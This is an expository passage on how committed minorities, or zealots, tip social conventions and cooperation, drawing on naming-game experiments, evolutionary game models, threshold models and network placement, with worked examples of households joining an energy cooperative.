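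In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured thresholds for many more pairs of conventions, including words for emotions, colours and shapes. They used four smaller language models and a mean-field calculation for large populations, where the critical share no longer depends on the number of agents. With a DeepSeek model and one pair of emotion words, a committed 3 percent could replace the first word with the second, but the reverse change required more than 63 percent. The thresholds for another pair were much closer, at 21 and 29 percent. In a third pair, the second word replaced the first spontaneously, and no committed share could bring the first back.

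Ashery and colleagues do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people, and a language model's preference for one letter is not evidence of what people prefer. But the best-response model that Centola and colleagues used for people implies a similar asymmetry. If matching on one name pays twice as much as matching on the other, a committed minority must make up about 43 percent of the group to overturn the better-paid name, but only about 10 percent to establish it in place of the other. The human experiment could not have shown such a difference because the players had no reason to prefer either name.

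## Does commitment work when holding back pays?

In the naming experiments, a player who kept the old name after everyone else had switched lost money. But a household that stays out of the shared-bill scheme keeps its 100 euros and still benefits from its neighbours' savings. Zealots in such a group have to win over people who can see that holding back pays. Evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread when people copy those who do well, helps work out when zealots can succeed.

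### Copying whoever earns more

In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) added zealots to three two-player games. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T. The values of S and T determine which game is being played.

| Game | T | S | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
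|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.5 | −0.5 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.5 | −0.5 | Defect | Defect |
| Hawk-dove, or chicken | 1.5 | 0.5 | Defect | Cooperate |

In a well-mixed population, everyone plays against everyone else. A randomly chosen player then looks at another and copies that player's behaviour with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

This is the Fermi rule, and β, the selection pressure, measures how strongly earnings influence whom people copy. Suppose defectors earn 0.3 more than cooperators. With β = 10, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches 95 percent of the time, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches 5 percent of the time. With β = 1, the figures are 57 and 43 percent, so people copy almost at random.

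Zealots always cooperate and copy nobody, but others can copy them. They can help by giving everyone they meet a cooperating partner, which changes the others' payoffs, and by setting an example that others may follow even if doing so doesn't improve their own payoff.

### Past the unstable point

If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns x + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT. The two are equal when

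x* = −S/(1 − S − T)

In a stag hunt this point is unstable. Cooperators earn more than defectors and gain followers above it, and they lose followers below it. With T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, x* is one half.

Zealots count towards that half. If they make up 20 percent of the population and everyone else defects, a zealot earns −0.2 and a defector 0.1. With β = 10, few ordinary players copy the zealots, and those who do soon switch back. The population settles with 1.5 percent of the ordinary players cooperating. But the zealots lower the unstable point from 50 to 30 percent of the ordinary players, and above that point cooperation spreads to everyone.

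With these payoffs, the population rests wherever

z = x(1 − e^(β(x − 1/2)))

Here z is the zealots' share of the whole population, and x includes them. For x below one half, the right-hand side has a maximum. If z exceeds it, the resting point near defection and the unstable point merge and disappear, as in the naming game, and everyone ends up cooperating. With β = 10, this threshold is 27 percent.

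In Cardillo and Masuda's simulations of 10,000 players, with the same payoffs and the same β, the jump to full cooperation came much earlier than in the equations, at about 15 percent. Cardillo and Masuda describe the two results as qualitatively the same, and both do show a jump, though at different positions. Part of the gap may arise because each simulated player met about ten random partners per round instead of everybody. Earnings therefore depended partly on luck, which makes comparisons of earnings less reliable, much as a lower β does.

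The equations also add zealots to a full population of ordinary players and measure their share as zealots per ordinary player, whereas in the simulations zealots replace ordinary players and the share is a fraction of everyone. Cardillo and Masuda report that the threshold in the equations falls from about 0.4 to about 0.08 when β falls from 10 to 1. As fractions of everyone, those are about 29 and 7 percent. Solving the equations more exactly gives 27 and 6 percent.

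The next table, calculated from the same equations, shows how much depends on selection pressure.

| β | Stag hunt: zealot share at which cooperation jumps | Prisoner's dilemma: zealot share at which everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 10 | 27% | 99% |
| 100 | 45% | practically 100% |

A few zealots are enough in the stag hunt when people pay little attention to earnings, because the game then behaves like the voter model. When people respond very strongly to earnings, the zealots' share of the population must itself be close to x*. Cardillo and Masuda found no critical mass in the stag hunt at β = 100, but they tested at most one zealot for every two ordinary players, or a third of everyone, and the jump occurs at a higher share. Similarly, the households in the ten-household discount scheme calculate exactly, and six of the ten have to be committed.

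### Zealots as a source of income for defectors

In the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, a defector earns 0.5 more than a cooperator, whatever everyone else does. Adding zealots raises both players' earnings equally. With β = 10 and 20 percent zealots, only about 0.2 percent of the ordinary players cooperate at any time, and they do so because they happened to copy somebody who was earning less.

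A lower selection pressure makes such copying more common, but cooperation still rises gradually with the number of zealots, and no small group sets off a large change. With β = 1, 10 percent zealots keep 17 percent of the others cooperating, 20 percent keep 39 percent, and 30 percent keep 66 percent. Players never gain by cooperating here, so followers stop cooperating and the zealots have to keep winning over new ones.

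In the hawk-dove game, zealots can make the others less cooperative. Without zealots, half of the population cooperates, because cooperating is worthwhile only while enough others defect. A zealot always gives way, so the best reply to one is to defect. With β = 10, the equations predict that 43 percent of ordinary players cooperate when a fifth of the population are zealots, and 35 percent when two-fifths are. The zealots crowd out other contributors, like the enthusiast in the middle-class district who phones city hall before a neighbour would have.

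The crowding out is only partial, so cooperation across the whole population, including the zealots, still rises from 50 percent to 55 and then 61 percent. The zealots therefore add to the public good, but their example doesn't spread to the others. It does spread under weak selection. With β = 1 and a fifth of the population committed, about 74 percent of the others cooperate.

### Other ways of copying

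Zealots had more power in an earlier model, from Masuda's *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, because the chance that people copied a player was directly proportional to that player's earnings. If a cooperator earns two-thirds as much as a defector, people copy the cooperator two-thirds as often. Under the Fermi rule with a high β, they would hardly copy the cooperator at all.

For a prisoner's dilemma in which S is zero, Masuda shows that everyone ends up cooperating if

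T ≤ 1 + y/w

where y is the number of zealots per ordinary player and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. With T = 1.5, full cooperation takes one zealot for every two ordinary players when w = 1, but only one for every twenty when w = 0.1.

Cardillo and Masuda also tried this rule, but their reported results are inconsistent. Their text gives a threshold of 0.3 in all three games, whether selection is strong or weak. Their table for strong selection gives 0.06 for the stag hunt, 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma and none for hawk-dove. Solving their equations at the selection strength stated in the table (w = 0.49) gives 0.06 for the stag hunt and about 0.25 for the other two games, or 5 and 20 percent of the whole population. Only the stag hunt has a jump, and the thresholds do fall as selection weakens.

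As in the naming game, zealots in a finite group always win eventually, even if they are so few that they have to win by chance. Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, point out that this is true even of a single zealot in a prisoner's dilemma. If the zealots are numerous enough to satisfy Masuda's condition, the time they take to win, counted in updates of one player each, grows only slightly faster than the size of the group; otherwise it grows exponentially.

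Nakajima and Masuda also treat a pure coordination game, in which players get 1 for matching and 0 for failing to match. The change is quick once zealots make up 17 percent of the population. The threshold is the same for majority rule in groups of three, because the two models have the same resting points.

Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking co-existence*, find that under proportional copying, enough zealots on one side can bring everyone to agreement, both in coordination games and in games where the two behaviours would otherwise coexist. They also find that no number of zealots is enough if small groups have more influence than their size would suggest, so that halving a group less than halves its influence. Once the zealots have won over nearly everyone, the last few holdouts are the small group, and their outsized influence keeps winning people back. Kitching and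 colleagues note that experiments with people have found influence of this kind.

### Do people copy those who earn more?

The threshold in a stag hunt can be 6 or 45 percent depending on β, so it matters how closely real people compare earnings. Masuda argues that they do so only loosely. He cites a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which people failed to copy the best earner about 30 percent of the time.

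That figure is hard to interpret. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* reports that players in a similar experiment did what their highest-earning neighbour had just done about 75 percent of the time. But the highest earner was nearly always a defector, so someone who defects without looking at anybody also appears to be copying success. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) remark in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* that there had been little or no evidence that people copy more successful opponents in such games.

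If people don't copy in this way, β has no fixed value to measure, and the thresholds describe only the model. No one has settled the question by planting zealots in an experiment with people. Cardillo and Masuda call for an experiment like Centola's that uses these games, and a 2023 survey, *How committed individuals shape social dynamics*, still lists experiments with people as future work.

### Hubs and total earnings

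Cardillo and Masuda also ran both games on networks of 1,000 players with six contacts each on average. In the stag hunt, cooperation jumped at a slightly smaller share of zealots than in a well-mixed population. The network mattered more in the prisoner's dilemma. Where everyone had a similar number of contacts, zealots raised cooperation little, even with β = 10. On scale-free networks, which have a few hubs, cooperation rose sharply once zealots made up more than 25 percent of the population.

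The paper prints S = 0.5 for this case, which with T = 1.5 would make it a hawk-dove game, but a minus sign is evidently missing. The conference slides *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games on networks triggered by zealots* (Cardillo, 2020) label the same graph S = −0.5, so the result concerns a prisoner's dilemma.

This depends, however, on how players count their earnings. In the main simulations they add up what they earn from all their contacts, so people with many contacts can earn far more. A cooperating hub with 60 contacts, 24 of whom cooperate, earns 24 from them and loses 18 to the other 36, which leaves 6. A defector with three contacts can't earn more than 4.5, so the hub looks successful and its neighbours copy it. If only 18 of the 60 cooperate, the hub ends up with −3 and its neighbours don't copy it. A hub needs more than a third of its contacts to cooperate to make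 a profit, which helps to explain why a small number of scattered zealots has so little effect.

When Cardillo and Masuda divided earnings by the number of contacts, hubs lost most of their advantage. The successful hub in the example then earns 0.1 per contact, while a defector with the same mix of contacts earns 0.6. Which method is more realistic depends on the situation. People may well admire a trader's total wealth, but a neighbour deciding whether to pay for solar panels is more likely to ask what a household like their own would gain. Cardillo and Masuda also placed the zealots at random, and they expect that fewer would be needed in better-chosen positions.

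On a grid, where nobody is a hub, unconditional cooperators can make others cooperate less. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, gave each player eight neighbours and added bots with fixed behaviour, 90 percent of which always cooperated. When the temptation to defect was small, ordinary cooperators survived without bots by forming compact clusters and supporting one another, and adding bots reduced cooperation among ordinary players. A likely reason is that a defector beside a cluster would normally run out of cooperators to exploit, but could keep exploiting the scattered bots. When the temptation was larger, cooperation died out without bots, and fewer than 10 percent of ordinary players cooperated even when bots made up half the population.

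These results apply to players who either cooperate or defect and who follow earnings closely. The bots helped when players instead cooperated with a certain probability each time.

### Giving only to those who give

The zealots described so far give to defectors and cooperators alike, but people who meet repeatedly can be more selective. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. An extortionist also rewards a partner for cooperating, but always keeps the larger part of the gain. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, 2012) found that extortion can help cooperation evolve in fairly large populations but doesn't last.

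In *Impact of Committed Minorities*, He, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested players committed to tit-for-tat and players committed to extortion. In each round of their game, a cooperator gives up c so that the partner gains b. The ordinary players can cooperate unconditionally, defect or extort, and they copy those who earn more. In a well-mixed population with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, cooperation went from extinct to universal when about 9 percent of the population were committed to tit-for-tat. With committed extortioners who took one and a half times their partner's gain, the same change occurred at about 12.5 percent.

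The 9 percent follows from a short calculation. When the partner is an unconditional cooperator or a defector, cooperating earns c less than defecting. When the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating earns b − c per round in the long run and defecting earns nothing. If a share ρ of the population plays tit-for-tat, cooperators therefore earn more than defectors when

ρ > c/b

With these payoffs, c/b is 9.1 percent. The same reasoning gives 12.7 percent for the extortioners, also close to the simulations.

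The 9 percent threshold is low because the benefit is eleven times the cost. If the benefit were only twice the cost, half of the population would have to play tit-for-tat. He and colleagues suggest that a critical mass of cooperation may be a universal principle, but because an ordinary change in payoffs raises the threshold this much, the result gives little reason to expect small minorities to succeed in general.

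The simulations also begin with a third of the ordinary players cooperating, a third defecting and a third extorting, so the committed minority tips a population that already contains cooperators. In He and colleagues' payoff table, two tit-for-tat players earn nothing from each other, although two players who both open by cooperating would earn b − c in every round. If all the ordinary players began as defectors, everyone, including the committed, would therefore earn zero. Nobody would have a reason to copy anybody else, and the population would not change.

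Unconditional cooperators have no such effect when people follow earnings closely. They give b to everyone, so a neighbour still earns c more by defecting than by cooperating. When earnings influence imitation only weakly, unconditional cooperators can bring about full cooperation because people copy what they see, while committed extortioners mostly spread extortion. A committed minority that doesn't know how its neighbours decide can therefore choose the wrong kind of commitment.

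The share of committed players needed also depends on the network. On scale-free networks with b = 1.8 and c = 0.8, He and colleagues saw cooperation rise markedly with 6 percent committed extortioners, whereas the formula for a well-mixed population would require 44 percent even for tit-for-tat. Scale-free networks were also the only ones on which unconditional cooperators raised cooperation under both weak and strong imitation. On a grid with a very small cost of cooperating, cooperation fell again once more than about 38 percent of the players were committed to tit-for-tat or extortion, because these committed players cut some of the others off from the cooperators.

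### What unconditional givers can still do

When people gain by holding back and notice this, someone who gives unconditionally mainly benefits those who don't give. But the gifts help more if they go disproportionately to cooperators. The American Institute of Physics describes a simulation by Majhi in which players met others who behaved the same way more often than they would by chance, and zealous cooperators promoted cooperation among the rest.

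Unconditional giving can also help if the public good requires a minimum number of contributors. *The art of compensation* (2022) finds that in such groups, members who always give have the same effect as shrinking both the group and the number of contributors it needs. If six households need four contributors and two always give, the other four behave like a group of four that needs two. This may make success much easier to reach. But if four households always give, the group already has enough contributors, so the other two can keep their money.

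Zealots can argue for cooperation as well as contribute money. *Awareness in collective decision-making* describes a public goods game in which people's opinions influence what they do. Fifteen well-connected members who persistently voiced support for cooperation won over the entire network. If they had only contributed, they would have made no difference, just like committed households under the shared bill. The result assumes that people will, to some degree, act on their opinions against their own financial interest.

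Tit-for-tat is hard to apply to a public good. In a two-player game, a player can withhold help from a defector without hurting anyone else. Under the shared bill, a committed household that stops paying because one neighbour didn't contribute also costs each of the other eight households 30 euros. The member discount provides some of the same incentive to cooperate without anyone having to retaliate, because a committed household that joins saves other members twice as much as it saves outsiders.

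## Where in the network do committed members do most?

Most of the models so far place committed members at random. Cardillo and Masuda expected that fewer zealots would be enough if they were better placed. Several placements look promising, and each works best in some model. A committed member could be a hub, whose behaviour many people see. A few could form a cluster and back one another up, or spread out to reach as many people as possible. They could also sit next to those who need the least persuading.

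### Two committed households out of ten

Suppose ten houses stand in a ring around a courtyard, and each household knows four others, the nearest two on either side. Two committed households have joined the energy cooperative. The other eight follow a rule from a simulation study by Siegel (2009), *Social Networks and Collective Action*. Each person has an internal motivation, b, which sums up all the reasons for and against taking part that don't depend on other people. The person takes part if

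b − (1 − share of contacts taking part) > 0

A household with b = 0.6 therefore joins once more than 40 percent of its contacts have joined, which means two of its four contacts. Households that have joined never leave.

If the houses are numbered 1 to 10 and the committed households live in 1 and 2, households 3 and 10 know both of them and join. Households 4 and 9 then have two contacts who are members, so they join too, followed by 5 and 8, and finally 6 and 7, which makes all ten members after four rounds. If the committed households instead live opposite each other, in houses 1 and 6, each of the other eight knows exactly one of them, so nobody else joins.

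The two committed households succeed at any distance of up to four houses, because then at least one household knows both. In a ring of ten, only the opposite position fails. But in a ring of 100, only eight of the 99 positions for the second household are close enough, so two committed households placed at random would succeed about 8 percent of the time.

If the other households are keener, with b = 0.8, each joins once one of its contacts is a member. Two committed households opposite each other then bring in everyone in one round, while two side by side need two rounds. If the others are less keen, with b = 0.4, each waits until three of its four contacts are members, so two committed households recruit no one, wherever they live.

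### Why a cluster helps and extra ties can hurt

Siegel simulated the same trade-off in populations of 1,000 people with varying motivations. Those with b above 1, whom Siegel calls rabble-rousers, take part whatever others do. In one population, where they made up about 4 percent, average participation ended at only 13 percent when everyone had ties to everyone else. Average participation was higher in networks with fewer ties. Its peak in a ring, where neighbours share many contacts, was more than twice its peak in a random network, where they share few.

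Extra ties dilute the influence of a few rabble-rousers. Suppose 4 percent of people are rabble-rousers, scattered at random, and everyone else waits until at least a quarter of their contacts have acted. Someone with four contacts needs to know only one rabble-rouser to get started, and has a 15 percent chance of knowing at least one. Someone with 25 contacts will probably know one too, but needs to know seven, and the chance of that is about 4 in 100,000.

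The result reverses when more people start unprompted. In a population with the same average motivation but more variation between people, about 9 percent were rabble-rousers, and participation reached 97 percent when everyone had ties to everyone. Extra ties only helped in this population. Bringing in nearly everyone took about 40 contacts per person in the random network and about 70 in the ring, because participation there could spread only from neighbour to neighbour.

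Committed people often cluster without planning to, because people tend to befriend those who resemble them (homophily). Centola (2013) reports that, in earlier studies, moderate homophily helped cooperation spread, but too much could impede it by making people's networks less diverse. A cluster can't help the rest of the group if nobody outside can see it.

### A clique that earns its influence

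Siegel's followers respond to how many of their contacts take part. A cluster can help for a different reason when people copy those who earn more. Miller and Knowles, in *Global Network Cooperation Catalysed by a Small Prosocial Migrant Clique*, simulated networks of up to 1,000 players with about four contacts each. Each player hosted a public goods game with their contacts and joined the games their contacts hosted. Players sometimes copied a randomly chosen contact who had earned more.

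Three cooperators who all knew one another joined a network of defectors. Only one of them was tied to the existing network, through two randomly chosen players. Like the other players, these migrants could copy a more successful contact, so they were not zealots. Cooperation still spread widely if the return on contributions was high enough. Two connected cooperators with a single tie to the network had much the same effect, but a lone cooperator did not.

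Miller and Knowles attribute the difference to "back-up" from the other migrants. The next table shows this effect, calculated from their payoff rules. Each contribution is 1 unit, which is quadrupled and divided equally among the players in that group. Each defector has four existing contacts, all of whom defect.

| Migrants | Ties to the network | Earnings of the migrant with those ties | Earnings of a defector it meets |
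|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.7 | 3.1 |

A lone migrant earns less than the defectors and will probably copy one of them. Back-up raises the migrant's earnings, so a defector may copy the migrant instead. The back-up members won't defect at first because they have no defecting contacts to copy.

Miller and Knowles acknowledge that the spread after the first conversion is harder to explain than the conversion itself. Under the same payoff rules, the first defector to switch then earns 1.7, while each of its old contacts earns 2.1. The converted defector may therefore switch back, although the clique can convert it again.

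The clique also has an advantage that real groups may lack. Because the game quadruples contributions in groups of any size, a contribution of 1 returns 1.33 to the contributor in a group of three, but only 0.8 in a group of five. Members of the clique therefore gain from contributing to the games they play only with one another, whatever the others do. Three households sharing an ordinary heating bill might have this advantage, but three opponents of a dictatorship would not.

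The comparison with a network that receives no migrants also makes the migrants look more powerful than they are. If nobody cooperates and no one new arrives, players have no cooperator to copy, so cooperation can't appear. Miller and Knowles also ran a version in which newcomers, half of whom began as cooperators, periodically replaced low earners. Most of these networks became cooperative even without the migrants. With a clique of three migrants, all 25 did so within 200 rounds of its arrival, so in this setting the clique made an already likely change quicker and more reliable.

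### A hub is easy to see but hard to persuade

Siegel illustrates the effect of a central position with six people, one of whom knows all the others, while the other five know only the central person. If the central person is a rabble-rouser, the other five see their only contact taking part, and those whose motivation, b, is above zero join. If the rabble-rouser is one of the outer five, only the central person sees them taking part, and they are one of that person's five contacts. The central person then joins only if their own b is above 0.8. Otherwise the movement ends with one participant.

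A hub is therefore a good position for someone who is already committed, but a bad one for someone who still needs persuading. The contrast is sharper in a larger star. With ten outer members, a starter at the edge is only one of the central person's ten neighbours, while a starter at the centre is still the only neighbour each outer member has.

The sociologist Roger Gould found in 1993 that the effects of a network's size and density depend on the position of the people who contribute unconditionally. The followers in his model contribute partly out of fairness to those who already do. Siegel's rule gives a similar result in the six-person star. Connecting everybody to everybody else weakens a starter at the centre, who was the only person each of the others saw and is now one of five. It helps a starter at the edge, because four more people can now see them.

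Committed members therefore need to be central too. Hyojoung Kim and Peter Bearman's *The Structure and Dynamics of Movement Participation* (1997) models people who influence one another's interest in a cause, and participation can spread in a cascade. In the model, collective action is more likely when the people with the strongest interest are also the most central. If the central people care little, they reduce the interest of those around them, and the same amount of enthusiasm at the edge of the network may achieve nothing.

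Siegel compared four kinds of network that resemble familiar social settings. In two of them, some people have a privileged position.

| Network | Who knows whom | What decides participation |
|---|---|---|
| Small world, like a modern city | Overlapping circles of contacts and a few distant ties | Whether starters can convince their own circle and still reach others |
| Village | Everyone within a small clique, and few people outside it | Which villages have starters, and whether the villages have contact |
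| Opinion leader | Most people know few others, and a few hubs know many | Whether the hubs are all keen |
| Hierarchy | One person above, several below, and some people at the same level | Whether the top is keen, and how many ties those below have with one another |

Nearly everyone took part over a wide range of settings when all the hubs were keen, and few did when all the hubs were reluctant. When the hubs' motivations were no different from anyone else's, participation was generally lower than in the small-world network. The hubs then controlled much of the spread, but keen and reluctant hubs worked against each other.

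In the hierarchy, leaders lost influence when their followers had many ties among themselves. Well-connected followers could start a movement that their leaders didn't want or suppress one that their leaders had started. A committed member at the top therefore achieves most when others have few people besides the leaders to watch.

### How much attention a starter receives

The conformity model leads to the same conclusion about hubs. Bruggeman, Sprik and Quax (2018), in *Cooperation for Public Goods Driven by Noise*, treat leaders as early cooperators to whom many people pay attention. In the simulations, these leaders could win over the defectors at a lower critical level of turmoil than early cooperators who received little attention. The paper gives no figures for the difference.

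The mean-field calculation for committed members offers a rough estimate. If everyone divides their attention in the same way, the effect of committed members depends on their share of the crowd's attention rather than their share of its members. When 5 percent of the crowd always cooperates but receives 10 percent of all attention, critical turmoil is 0.149, the same as with twice as many committed members in ordinary positions, instead of 0.193. If committed members receive more than a third of all attention, the crowd needs no turmoil.

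This fits with Bruggeman and Sprik's finding that critical turmoil didn't depend on whether a few people (hubs) had far more ties than the rest. Hubs matter when they start the cooperation themselves, but make little difference when it starts by accident anywhere in the network.

Follower counts can be misleading because followers divide their attention among everyone they watch. If they divide it equally, someone with ten followers who each watch three people gets the equivalent of more than three followers' full attention, while someone with 100 followers who each watch 50 people gets the equivalent of only two. A caretaker whom a few isolated tenants rely on could therefore be a better starter than a neighbour with many acquaintances.

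### An organiser who picks the right people

The hubs in these models influence others by example. Marwell, Oliver and Prahl (1988) instead studied hubs who recruit people directly. They imagine 400 city employees who live outside the city and face a new rule that would force them to move. An organiser asks colleagues to sign an all-or-nothing pledge to campaign for an exemption, and pays a fixed cost for each person who takes part. Only the organiser's direct contacts can sign.

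Suppose each employee can provide 6 percent of the effort that would make success certain. An organiser then needs 17 recruits. If everyone has the same number of contacts, ten at most, no organiser can recruit that many. When Marwell and colleagues let some people have more contacts than others, 11 percent of groups could be certain of success, and the share that achieved nothing fell from 79 to 37 percent. These percentages depend on the range of networks and costs they chose, but the reason for the improvement is general. When the average member has too few contacts, a group needs somebody with unusually many.

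A larger circle also helps when the organiser can't approach everyone in it. Suppose one colleague in ten would give 20 hours to the campaign and the others would give one hour each. An organiser with ten contacts typically knows one generous colleague, so five calls yield 24 hours of work. An organiser with 50 contacts typically knows five, and can get 100 hours from the same number of calls. Marwell and colleagues call this choice of targets selectivity. They hadn't expected it, and worked it out only after their simulations showed that centralisation, the concentration of ties in a few people, always helped.

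Selectivity also makes the cost of organising less important. When the cost per recruit rose, contributions fell only half as much in groups with the most unequal resources as in groups with the most equal. An organiser who needs only two or three big contributors can afford expensive calls. Denser ties also raised contributions, since they gave everyone more people to call.

Marwell and colleagues doubt that ties between cliques matter much for this kind of action. A parish priest who knows people in every clique can coordinate them, whereas the same number of ties spread among many people gives nobody an overview. The campaign also doesn't have to reach everyone, as long as one person can reach a few people with enough interest and resources.

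In their account, the size of the organiser's network matters far more than the organiser's interest in the cause. This seems to contradict Kim and Bearman, but the simulation tries each of the 400 employees as organiser and records only the best result. It also assumes that organisers know exactly what everyone would give, so no campaign fails after it begins. Even so, centralisation helped less when interest varied more, because the best-connected person was then more likely to care too little to organise anything.

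Oliver and Marwell later wrote that the finding about centralisation was specific to this model and depended particularly on selectivity. If organisers knew nothing about their contacts, they would have to choose among them at random. Having many contacts would still help them find enough people, but not better ones.

*Social networks*, a chapter of the 1993 book in which Marwell and Oliver collected their theory, extends the model from a single organiser to small groups that pool their resources and act together. The members of such a group should have as few contacts in common as possible. In the ring of ten houses, two committed households side by side know only four of the others between them, while two on opposite sides know all eight. If an installer will come only for at least eight customers, the side-by-side pair can't sign up enough, because they can reach at most six households,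 including themselves. The pair on opposite sides, which failed to persuade anyone by example, can sign up all ten.

### Starting with the easily persuaded

Committed members can also look for people with low thresholds. In the ring of ten, suppose only the household in house 1 is committed, and the household in house 2 will join once one of its contacts has, instead of two. It joins in the first round. Houses 1 and 2 then have the same effect as two committed households, and everyone else follows. If the easily persuaded household lived in house 6, it wouldn't know the committed one, and no one else would join.

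Janssen (2019), in *Nudging agents in social networks for collective action*, simulated campaigns that nudge a small set of people to set off a cascade of cooperation. Targeting the people most open to social influence was more effective than targeting those with the most or the best connections. One likely reason is that hubs are harder to nudge because they see many people who are still doing nothing.

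A committed member can still be useful at a hub. Janssen's campaigns have to change the behaviour of the people they target, which is easiest with people who respond to influence. A committed member already cooperates, so all that matters is who sees it. So if a hub is already committed, it makes sense to use its visibility, but if all the hubs are undecided, it may be better to begin with people who are easier to influence.

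People who are easily persuaded to join are less reliable allies if they are just as easily persuaded to leave. This problem doesn't arise under Siegel's rule, because nobody who joins ever leaves. In a real group, a household that joined because of one committed neighbour may drop out after talking to two sceptical ones, unless the committed neighbour stays close by.

### Scattered members who move around

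In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, committed members could move by swapping places with an ordinary neighbour, unlike in the models discussed so far. Ordinary members moved only when swapped, and they adopted whichever convention was more common around them. Without movement, the committed minority had to make up about 25 percent of the population to tip the majority. With even a little movement, it needed only about a tenth of that share.

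The simulations began with the committed members spread evenly, which is a poor placement under this rule. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, an ordinary member adopts the new convention only if at least three neighbours use it. When a quarter of the population is committed, most ordinary members have only about one committed neighbour. Success then depends on chance clusters of committed members.

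Movement produces such meetings repeatedly, and the converts can sometimes keep the new convention after the committed members have left. Four converts in a square each have two neighbours who use the new convention and two who use the old one. Since a tie leaves people's behaviour unchanged, none of them switches back. Moving members therefore have some of the advantages of a cluster and still reach as widely as scattered members.

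Mobility was much more strongly associated with the tipping point (rank correlation of −0.69) than the choice between a grid and a small-world network was (−0.08). Longer memories raised the tipping point, as in the model Centola and colleagues used for the naming experiment. When committed members could move, denser networks also raised it, because each committed member was a smaller part of what people saw.

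When committed members move, longer simulations produce a lower tipping point, because the new convention eventually took over in most of the settings tested. In the equation fitted to the simulations, doubling the share of committed members cuts the time to full adoption by almost two-thirds.

Nobody in this model loses money by adopting a convention. But if the residents of one staircase join an energy cooperative that still runs at a loss, they may need their committed neighbour to stay. An activist who has moved on to the next staircase can no longer reassure them or count towards the number of members needed to keep their membership worthwhile.

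### Why the models disagree

The best placement differs between models mainly because they are built on different assumptions about how a neighbour's contribution changes a person's incentive to contribute. Siegel assumes that every additional participant makes taking part more attractive, which is close to a stag hunt. In most of the examples, one contributor isn't enough to persuade a neighbour, so starters have to reinforce one another. Siegel notes that the model leaves out the later stage, when people begin to rely on others' contributions.

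In a game of chicken, people have less need to contribute when a neighbour does. Suppose the households around the courtyard need a long ladder, and each can borrow one from anyone it knows. If the owners of the only two ladders live side by side, four households know neither of them, and one or two of those four will buy a ladder. If the owners live opposite each other, every household can borrow one and nobody else buys. Scattering the owners gives everyone access at the lowest total cost but brings in no further contributors.

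The next table applies five rules to the same ring of ten. Only the rule and the position of the two committed households change.

| What the others respond to | Committed households side by side | Committed households opposite each other |
|---|---|---|
| They join once two contacts have joined | All ten join | Only the committed two join |
| They join once one contact has joined | All ten join, in two rounds | All ten join, in one round |
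| They contribute only if no contact has | One or two others contribute | Nobody else contributes |
| They sign an all-or-nothing pledge if a committed contact asks | Up to six sign | All ten can sign |
| They gain by holding back whatever others do | Only the committed two join | Only the committed two join |

The last row is the shared-bill scheme among households that calculate, where no position in the network helps. In a public goods game, Miller and Knowles get a different result because their players copy successful contacts and contributors in a small enough clique get back at least what they put in.

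The models also differ in what a hub does. In Siegel's model, and in that of Bruggeman and colleagues, a hub's example has more influence when its followers watch few other people. In the model of Marwell and colleagues, a hub makes requests of its contacts, and it doesn't matter how many other people they know. A well-connected tenant could therefore be the right person to ask neighbours for pledges even if they are the wrong person to lead by example.

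All these comparisons come from simulations and small calculations, and they assume that someone can see the network and choose where to place the committed members. A group that doesn't know which rule its members follow can still get some idea by asking those who are waiting what would lead them to join. The committed members should concentrate on one circle of friends if people want to see several friends join first, and spread out if people would join as soon as anyone they know does.

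## Do ties between subgroups spread cooperation or dilute it?

Bridging ties can spread cooperation from one circle of friends to the rest of the group, but they also expose the active circle to people who are still holding back. The results of two simulations by Bruggeman and Sprik seem to conflict on which effect is stronger.

### Two groups and ten cliques

Bruggeman and Sprik simulate 20 people in two cliques of ten, where everyone watches everyone else in their own clique. Interest in the public good is 0.5 in one clique and 0.25 in the other, and turmoil is 0.09 for everyone. While the cliques are separate, only the more interested one cooperates. Bruggeman and Sprik then rewire each tie with a probability of 10 percent, detaching one end and attaching it to someone else. About nine of the 90 ties move, and most of these now link the two cliques. Both cliques soon cooperate. The less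 interested clique needs less turmoil to cooperate than it would on its own, but it holds the more interested clique back somewhat.

The formula for H, which measures how far people are out of step, shows why. An ordinary clique of ten needs three accidental cooperators, who raise H by 3.0, while the keen clique needs two, who raise it by 1.0. At a turmoil of 0.09, the keen clique is more than four billion times as likely to get the accidental cooperators it needs.

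Suppose one of an ordinary member's nine contacts is a keen member who already cooperates. If the ordinary member switches, H rises by 0.92 instead of 1.5, so the switch is about 650 times as likely each time the computer tries it. With three such contacts, the ordinary member joins without needing a chance fluctuation.

The same tie hinders the keen clique much less. A keen person who cooperates first raises H by 0.83 with one ordinary contact, compared with 0.75 without it, and the contact makes that person about 40 percent as likely to go first.

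The other simulation starts with 100 people in ten separate cliques of ten, all with an interest of 0.25. Here rewiring makes cooperation harder, as critical turmoil rises when more ties lead out of the cliques, most steeply over the first few swaps. No clique has a higher interest than the rest, so none can be relied on to tip early and help the others. Accidental cooperators also lose influence over their own clique. If every member has swapped two of their nine contacts for outsiders, each member watches, on average, only 2.3 of three accidental cooperators in their clique, so the clique usually needs a fourth.

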